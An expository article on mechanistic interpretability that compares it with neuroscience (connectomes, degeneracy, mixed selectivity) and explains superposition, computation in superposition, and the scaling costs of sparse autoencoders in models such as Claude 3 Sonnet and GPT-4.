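Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from processors to brains, and they recorded only the first moments of each game. They write that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Researchers who study small networks often have both advantages, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. The warning about lesions applies most to ablation in a general-purpose language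 model, where a head whose removal ruins one task may still do a general job that many tasks rely on, as an adder does.

### Wiring diagrams of worms and flies

Researchers published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, fewer than the 512 in the network that Nanda and colleagues decoded. In 2019, the review *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concluded that the physical connections could not predict how the whole nervous system produces behaviour.

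Part of the reason is that the diagram leaves out some of the ways neurons signal to each other. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) reports how other neurons responded when researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time. The signals did not spread as expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, molecules that drift through the tissue and affect cells with no direct connection. Valverde-Albacete (2026), in *Every route counts, but some count more*, therefore models the worm's nervous system as five combined layers of signalling: electrical contacts, synapses, monoamines (such as dopamine), neuropeptides and hormones.

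Researchers can now predict parts of the worm's behaviour, but not from its wiring alone. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and uses stimulation data to investigate which connections excite and which inhibit. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. It simplifies the problem by treating each neuron as independent of the others once the behaviour is known, so it doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

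A simulation of everything the worm does remains a goal, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). An ordinary home computer would have enough memory and speed to run one. Nobody knows how much anatomical, molecular and physiological detail the simulation would need.

It is also hard to tell whether a simulation works because of the wiring. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs, and the researchers call the simulation biologically meaningless. Faithfulness scores for circuits in language models have the same weakness, because a circuit can reproduce the right behaviour by a different mechanism from the model's, as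 some of Drori's pruned circuits did with pronouns.

In *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, Nichele (2026) used the worm's wiring as a fixed network and trained only a small output module. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better. However, the results depended heavily on the set-up, and a poor score on benchmark tasks is weak evidence of how well the wiring suits a worm.

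In flies, the wiring has been more informative when researchers combined it with an idea of what a circuit is for. A connectome of a female fly's brain, published in 2024, covers 139,255 neurons. A connectome of a male's whole central nervous system followed in 2026, and *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) puts its size at about 166,700 neurons. *Scientists Use a Brain Map to Predict a Virtual Fruit Fly's Movements* (Xu, 2026, in Chinese) describes a simulation by Mason McGill and colleagues that combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with a guess about its function. When they had the simulated network detect moving objects in videos, the activity of its neurons matched recordings from live flies. The team has since connected a simulation of a fly's nerve cord to a digital body with 96 leg muscles. Activating one group of simulated neurons makes the walking body turn left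 or right.

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, worked much like researchers looking for a circuit in a language model. They simulated the fly's nerve cord, activated the neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and found that one of them drove rhythmic leg activity more strongly than the rest. They then pruned the network to three neurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory, that could still generate the rhythm.

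The worm is an imperfect warning for interpretability because so much is missing from its connectome. An artificial network is more like the microprocessor in this respect, because its weights leave nothing out and anyone who has them can run the network exactly.

### Different circuits, same rhythm

Even a complete account of one animal's circuit may not fit the next animal. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a crustacean circuit that produces a rhythm for the stomach, varying the connection strengths and cell properties. They found that widely different settings could produce almost indistinguishable rhythms. Biologists call such a system degenerate, meaning that different structures can perform the same function. Researchers therefore can't infer the settings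 from the rhythm, or from a diagram that shows only which cells connect.

Artificial networks are degenerate too. Two networks that do modular addition perfectly can use different frequencies, and Zhong and colleagues trained some that combine the numbers in different ways. Researchers can read each network's parameters exactly, but they can't assume that a map of one network will fit another trained on the same task.

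The consequences for large models depend on how much the differences matter. Olah and colleagues imagine that if similar features and circuits keep recurring, researchers could look up the visual features of each new model in something like a periodic table. McCracken and colleagues found a loose description that fits all the modular-addition networks, which suggests an intermediate case where networks share a general structure but differ in detail.

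### From single neurons to populations

Neuroscientists once hoped to describe the brain one cell at a time. The extreme version of this idea is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference, describes how researchers joked about such cells and then, in the early 2000s, found neurons rather like them in human brains. But many neurons can't be described so simply, and both brains and artificial networks tend to spread information across many neurons.

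Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory, respond to combinations of things, a property called mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The researchers could still read each aspect of the task from the population as a whole after removing every neuron's preference for that aspect.

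Mixed responses can also be useful. Suppose one neuron signals a first cue ($x=1$ if it is present, otherwise 0) and another signals a second cue, $y$. A later neuron should activate when exactly one cue is present. It can't do this by adding up weighted inputs and comparing the total with a threshold, because if each cue alone is enough to activate it, both together will be too. A third neuron that responds only to the combination, $xy$, solves the problem:

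$$x + y - 2xy$$

This is 1 when one cue is present and 0 when neither or both are.

Interpretability researchers similarly moved from studying single neurons to studying directions, which are combinations of neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. To follow the feature, a researcher has to look at those neurons together, and other researchers have since re-examined the network's polysemantic neurons in this way.

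However, the two fields explain the mixing differently. Olah and colleagues think a network mixes cars with dogs to save neurons, and that later layers can separate them again because cars and dogs rarely appear together. In their account the combination has no meaning of its own, whereas in the example with two cues, the next neuron uses the combination itself. If a network mixes features because later neurons use the combination, a method that separates them into independent directions could miss part of the computation.

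Population methods don't guarantee an explanation either. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method found these important variables without any prior knowledge of the chip, but they reveal very little about how the processor computes. A direction that follows a meaningful property of a text could reveal just as little about how a language model uses that property.

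### Objections to the analogy

The conference report is by a neuroscientist who heard Olah ask the audience for help understanding language models. The writer agrees that these models are easier to study than brains and that some of the same tools work on both, but thinks they differ from brains in fundamental ways. Many researchers who cared mainly about intelligent systems have moved to AI, while those who stayed in neuroscience tend to want to understand animals, so explaining a chatbot doesn't answer their question.

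Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, object to the way scientists use artificial networks as models of the brain. They argue that before about 2010, researchers built such networks to explore what their theories implied and did not count a good fit to the data as proof of an explanation, but that many have since come to treat accurate prediction as understanding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability could make a similar mistake, for instance by accepting a description of a neuron because it predicts the neuron's activation, although Guest and Martin's criticism isn't aimed at their field.

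Brains may also be organised differently from chips. Engineers can explain a chip level by level, from transistors to adders to the whole processor. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Jonas and Kording suggest that brain areas may be more specialised than regions of a chip, which would make it more reasonable to study them separately. They add that this apparent specialisation could be an illusion.

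Unlike artificial neurons, biological neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and communicate through diffusing chemicals as well as direct connections. The slow progress on the worm therefore doesn't mean that a language model will be just as hard to understand.

The comparison shows that a system with few parts can still be hard to explain. Researchers understand the addition network better than the worm, although the network has more neurons.

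Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the ten curve detectors and spent months. Even at one month for every ten neurons, the 36,864 in GPT-2 small would take about 300 years. They don't think every neuron needs so much attention, since they understood the basics of the curve family at first glance. But a quick look at neuron 379's top examples could have wrongly suggested that it detects clocks.

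## More features than neurons: superposition

Neuron 379 took months to study but turned out to have one main meaning. Other neurons may have no single meaning, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. If 100 neurons represent 1,000 features, some neurons have to respond to several features each. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks in which far fewer features are active at any moment than there are neurons. A recipe, for example, might activate features for food and instructions, but not for tax law or baseball. Superposition works because features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little confusion.

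### A toy model with known features

In a real network, researchers have no list of features to check their findings against. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore made up the features themselves. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

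$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the smaller space. Multiplying by $W^\top$ measures how far $h$ points in each feature's direction, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each result. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by an importance $I_i$ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

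If all the directions were at right angles, the model would recover every feature unchanged. But a space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ such directions. Any additional feature has to overlap with others, so when one is active, those it overlaps with seem slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the network arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then

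$$W^\top W x = (1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so they cause no error. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false signals of 0.31, but it would reduce feature 1 to 0.69. The network can make up for that by lengthening all five vectors by a factor of about 1.2 and using a bias of −0.45. The table shows the reconstructed values of all five features.

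| Active features | Vectors of length 1, no bias | Longer vectors, bias of −0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias recovers a single fully active feature exactly but fails when two occur together. Neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 both come back 45% too strong. When features 1 and 3 are active, the output contains feature 2 instead. No decoder could fix this, because the vectors for 1 and 3 add up to exactly the vector for feature 2 at a strength of 0.62. The large bias also distorts weak activations, turning 0.5 into 0.28. The trained networks end up with a slight negative bias.

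These failures are rare when the features are sparse. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more occur together in only about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each were active half the time.

### How sparsity decides which features share a dimension

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for two features in one dimension. The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other, or represent both by pointing them in opposite directions. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, and the importance is 1 for the first and $I$ for the second. If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is guess its average value, and the expected loss is

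$$I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)$$

If it stores the two in opposite directions, with no bias, errors occur only when both are active:

$$(1+I)\,\frac{p^2}{6}$$

The loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to $p$, while the loss from interference is proportional to $p^2$, so packing gives a lower loss once features are rare enough. For equally important features, this happens below $p = 4/7$, or about 57%. At 5%, the loss from packing is about a nineteenth of the loss from dropping one of them. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the network should drop it unless $p$ is below 16%. If it is ten times as important, the network should give it the whole dimension and drop the first feature when $p$ is above 16%.

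Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance. They found the three outcomes, separated by sharp boundaries, that a similar calculation had predicted. When all features were always active, networks with 20 features and five dimensions represented only the five most important features. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in opposite pairs, and eventually the most important ones did too. A network without the ReLU never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions, because it cannot filter out interference.

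With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the directions formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues used

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature in an opposite pair gets half a dimension and one in a pentagon gets two-fifths. They think there is a good chance that these tidy shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model. Features that tend to occur together ended up at right angles where possible, while features that never did so tended to point in opposite directions. That fits the explanation that Olah and colleagues gave for mixing cars with dogs in InceptionV1.

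### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The compressed layer in this toy model has no activation function, so, as in the residual stream, its individual dimensions have no special status. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer, the features lined up with individual neurons. In networks with ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were common and several when they were rare. At intermediate frequencies, some networks had neurons of both kinds. For each sparsity level, the researchers showed only the best of 1,000 trained networks, so a typical one may be less tidy.

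Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can also be polysemantic without it. Suppose a network has two neurons for two unrelated quantities, $x$ and $y$, and has to multiply them. A network can't multiply directly, but it can approximate squares, and

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

The product of two numbers $x$ and $y$ equals $((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2)/4$. For 3 and 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. A network that multiplies this way could have one neuron that responds to $x+y$ and another that responds to $x-y$. Each neuron would seem to have two unrelated meanings, even though the network has as many neurons as features. A researcher could recover $x$ and $y$ by rotating the axes. In superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation gives each feature its own axis. Researchers then need a larger set of directions, which they usually look for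 with sparse autoencoders.

### How many features fit

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their overlap is a sum of many small positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel out. In $d$ dimensions the typical size of the overlap is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The chance of an overlap larger than $\varepsilon$ falls roughly as $e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ directions has about $N^2/2$ pairs, so one can choose roughly

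$$N \approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

random directions before any two are likely to overlap by more than $\varepsilon$. If the limit is 0.2, which means angles between 78° and 102°, this gives about 2,200 directions in 768 dimensions and 4.7 million in 1,536. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. For the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the formula gives about 4 × 10³⁵.

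Small overlaps add up when many features are active at once. If $k$ features are active, their combined interference could reach $k\varepsilon$ in the worst case, so $\varepsilon$ has to be smaller than about $1/k$. Substituting $1/k$ for $\varepsilon$ in the formula gives around $4k^2 \ln N$ dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* proves that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log N$ is enough to store $N$ features and read each one with a weighted sum. It also proves that this number can't be reduced much. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore requires about four times as many dimensions.

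A larger model's residual stream could thus contain vastly more features than a small one's, even though it is only about ten times as wide. Listing every neuron would not put an upper limit on the number of features. But the formulas give a capacity, and a trained model may use only a tiny part of it. *How Much Superposition Is There?* used 16,000 features for a synthetic benchmark with 768 dimensions and concluded that this produced enough overlap to be realistic.

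Superposition might also help explain why larger models make better predictions. The average squared overlap between random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/d$, so interference between features shrinks as a model gets wider. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* uses the toy model of Elhage and colleagues to argue that this is an important reason why loss falls with model size.

### From toy models to real ones

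Superposition is certain in the toy model because Elhage and colleagues chose the features and could read each one's direction from $W$. They warn that it is very unclear which results carry over to real networks. Applying the idea to a language model requires assuming that its features are directions, that few of them are active at once, and that there are more of them than dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* noted that the field lacked a principled way to measure superposition, and proposed a measure that depends on sparse autoencoders. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the original evidence from InceptionV1.

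Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether features are directions at all. He trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations, depending on the vector's length. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. If features were simply directions, lengthening a vector should strengthen the same feature, and adding two vectors should produce both features. However, because Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, they show that a model can respond to directions in complicated ways but are weaker evidence about how it normally stores features.

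*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* offers some of the most direct evidence from a network trained on real text. The model has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Its direct path from the current token to the next is a table with 16.8 million entries, but the model computes that table from two matrices that together contain at most 2.1 million numbers. It can't set each entry independently, so some entries come out wrong.

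One such entry is the largest one for "IN" on the direct path, which affects words like "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The entry favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so it makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. The model still does well because its other paths outweigh this entry.

The researchers also rewrote the whole network as 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions and features from a learned dictionary. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. But a connection's size did not reliably indicate whether it was useful, and the helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's parameters, so the remaining description would be very long even without interference. These results concern compression in the residual stream, and the neurons of an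 MLP layer may work differently.

### Storing features and computing with them

Storing a feature only requires that a later layer can read it, while computing means producing new features from old ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it produces more features than it has neurons.

A standard test is the logical AND of two features that are each 0 or 1. One neuron can compute it as $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, which is 1 only if both features are 1. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues constructed a layer that computes all the pairs for $m$ features, with a small error, using roughly $m^{2/3}$ neurons. For 1,000 features that is 100, although the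 formula leaves out logarithmic factors that make the actual number larger. They also designed layers that correct errors, so that a deep network of width $d$ can emulate a sparse one of width about $d^{1.5}$. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves lower bounds on the number of neurons needed.

*Circuits in Superposition 2*, which Linda Linsefors co-wrote, shows how circuits can share neurons across many layers. It packs $T$ small circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer, into a network with $D$ neurons per layer. Each neuron in a small circuit has copies in several of the large network's neurons, and no two circuits share more than one neuron. The network averages the copies to read a circuit's result, so with ten copies, another active circuit can distort the average by at most a tenth of its own activation.

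Errors grow from the second layer onwards. Active circuits leak a little into inactive ones, and the next layer passes some of that noise back. An inactive circuit has no activation of its own, but its weights are still there and still transmit noise. All $T$ circuits can therefore contribute to the error, including the ones the current input doesn't use. If at most $z$ circuits are active at a time, the numbers of circuits that a network can run and merely store are, apart from constants and logarithms,

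$$T_{\text{compute}} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{store}} \approx \frac{1}{d}\,e^{D/(8zd)}$$

Doubling a network's width roughly squares the number of features it can store, but allows only four times as many circuits. A layer of width $D$ has $D^2$ weights and a circuit of width $d$ needs $d^2$, so the limit on the number of circuits means that they can't have more weights in total than the network.

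The follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested the design by setting the weights of a six-layer network by hand. Each circuit had four neurons per layer and rotated a two-dimensional vector whenever an on-off signal was active. With 1,000 neurons per layer, $D^2/d^2$ is 62,500, but the researchers had trouble fitting in about 500 circuits, only twice as many as would fit if each had its own neurons. Noise switched on inactive circuits, and the errors then grew quickly. This result doesn't contradict the formula, which describes very wide networks and ignores constants. A commenter on the post reported a different design that makes no errors, but only if one circuit is active at a time.

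These designs don't show whether training produces anything similar. One toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced its advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network of the same size to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Doubling an error multiplies this loss by 16 instead of four, which favours many small errors over a few large ones. This network appeared to compute all 100 functions, using a different small set of neurons for each feature. Language models are not trained with this loss, however.

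Networks can also learn solutions that theorists didn't design. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of features and found dense circuits, whereas *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that each circuit will use few neurons. That prediction applies to computation over several layers, where noise builds up. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the mechanism the researchers had built by hand.

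### Linsefors's case against superposition in MLP neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer compresses features in its residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models that use nearly all of their capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere.

Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. The residual stream also has much more need for compression. Finally, VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, found fewer active pieces than neurons in the MLP layers.

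GPT-2 small supports the point about compression, since its residual stream has only one dimension for every 48 neurons.

The argument from noise is harder to settle. Hänni and colleagues proved that deep networks can, in principle, compute in superposition and still save neurons after correcting errors. But their result applies to very wide networks and sparse circuits, and it doesn't show that training finds such a solution. Linsefors's view is compatible with the proof if, at realistic sizes, error correction uses more neurons than superposition saves. The rotation experiment suggests that it does, but it tested only one general-purpose design at one width. The evidence from VPD depends on how completely the method finds a model's circuits, and circuits that few inputs activate would be the easiest to miss.

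*Rotations in Superposition* suggests that many facts don't need separate circuits, which could explain why language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. For example, a model could use the same neurons to store that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France, because both facts lead to the answer "Paris". Looking up a fact may also take fewer layers than the rotations did, so errors may build up less. These ideas, which the post calls speculative, also make the definition of computing in superposition harder to apply, because the number of features depends on whether one counts each fact or only the shared lookup.

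In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found evidence of this kind of sharing. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model adds the token "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output for inputs that look unrelated. Because a neuron's output weights are fixed, one that served two unrelated features should often add both at once. Shone and Dunlap saw this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This low rate supports Linsefors's claim about MLP neurons, as far as Shone and Dunlap's method can recognise the concepts in a neuron's output.

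Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on the rotation experiment, reports very early results from splitting up the weights of models like GPT-2 small. These models rarely seemed to have more of the simplest circuit pieces than neurons in a layer. He expects much wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

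## Learned dictionaries of features and their cost at scale

To find features in superposition, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder. This second, simpler network learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction that ideally corresponds to one feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer, which gives a vector $x$ for every token. The encoder converts $x$ into one number for each dictionary entry. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the encoder

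$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

It subtracts a fixed vector $b_d$, compares the rest with a learned pattern for each entry, and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the entries' directions $d_i$, each of length 1, in proportion to those numbers:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

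The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity rule, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for every unit of activation, so using an entry lowers the total loss only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds.

Suppose the dictionary contains the five directions of the pentagon from the toy model, and $x$ has length 1 and points along direction 2. The decoder can rebuild $x$ from entry 2 at a strength of 1, or from entries 1 and 3 at a strength of 1.62 each, because their sum points the same way. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $3.24\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first. This preference assumes that few features are active at once, and it fails, as in the toy model, when features 1 and 3 are both active.

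The penalty also makes the numbers too small. For a single entry with a true strength of 1, the loss $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so $\lambda = 0.2$ gives $f = 0.9$. Some later autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest numbers, a rule called TopK.

The features in a learned dictionary are unlabeled, so researchers still have to label each one and test the label, much as they would for a neuron.

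Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid using a second network by training language models in which very few neurons could be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron activates in one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron activates in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Training an autoencoder on squared error doesn't necessarily do so.

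### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of the transformer's activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 entries.

A human rater scored samples of features and neurons on a scale up to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Cammarata explains that a 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. The gap was much smaller in an automated test, in which a language model read a description of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens it makes more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

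One feature in the dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share is 98% when the activation is strong and 25% when it is barely above zero. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would probably have missed the feature. Bricken and colleagues chose this example partly because a program can easily recognise Arabic characters, which let them check the feature in a way they couldn't have checked one for fantasy games.

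The entries could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the result. Many of its entries responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that dictionaries from untrained models can get automated interpretability scores similar to those from trained ones. A good score therefore needs support from interventions, like the one on the Arabic feature.

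To measure how much of the layer's work a dictionary captures, researchers feed the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ to the rest of the model in place of $x$. They compare the resulting loss with the loss when they set the layer's activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The dictionary with 4,096 entries recovered 79%, and the one with 131,072 recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features, with each further gain taking more entries than the last.

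### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Two groups applied the method to leading commercial models within a year. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). Some entries in these dictionaries never activate on a large sample of text, so the number in use is smaller than the nominal size.

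| Model | Dictionary entries | Unused | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Unused entries are partly a training problem. The OpenAI researchers found that up to 90% of entries went unused in some large autoencoders before they changed the encoder's starting weights and trained inactive entries to reconstruct the leftover error.

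The Claude dictionaries contained recognisable and often abstract features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. But the dictionaries lacked features for much of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

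The reconstructions were also incomplete. On average, each Claude dictionary used fewer than 300 entries per token and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When the OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction, the model's loss rose to that of one trained with about a tenth of the compute.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that this problem was general and that many people outside the field didn't know about it. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which may reduce performance further.

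The percentages usually reported can make a large drop in performance look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero and to 2.5 when they insert the dictionary. The dictionary recovers 95% of the loss, but the 0.5 increase could be the difference between a leading model and a much weaker one. The same increase matters more at a low loss than at a high one, because the last improvements take the most compute. Replying to Bushnaq, Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the zero baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, also agreed but noted that converting a loss into compute requires the right scaling curve, which is hard to find.

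### Why the cost grows

Rare concepts are the clearest reason that dictionaries have to grow. Templeton and colleagues looked for entries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text. A concept was more likely than not to have its own entry if its frequency was at least about one divided by the number of entries in use. With 12 million entries in use, the threshold is about one occurrence per 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion entries in use.

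Suppose the same relationship held for Llama 3 70B, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions. Each entry needs 8,192 numbers in the encoder and as many in the decoder, so a billion entries would take about 16 trillion parameters for a single layer, more than 200 times the size of the model. Templeton and colleagues expected that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model took.

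Larger models also seem to need larger dictionaries. The OpenAI researchers found that, with the number of active entries fixed, a larger model needed more entries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding entries reduced that error more slowly. This is direct evidence that the method gets harder as models grow, although reconstruction error doesn't measure how easy the entries are to understand.

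Some of the growth comes from feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The smallest dictionary for the one-layer model had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. Bricken and colleagues could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. A still larger dictionary had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

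Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary summarises a larger one, so researchers may not need to find the right size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, questioned whether a right size exists. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that an entry for Einstein broke down into entries such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An autoencoder may learn a single entry for Einstein because training favours using fewer entries at once, even if the model uses the three properties separately.

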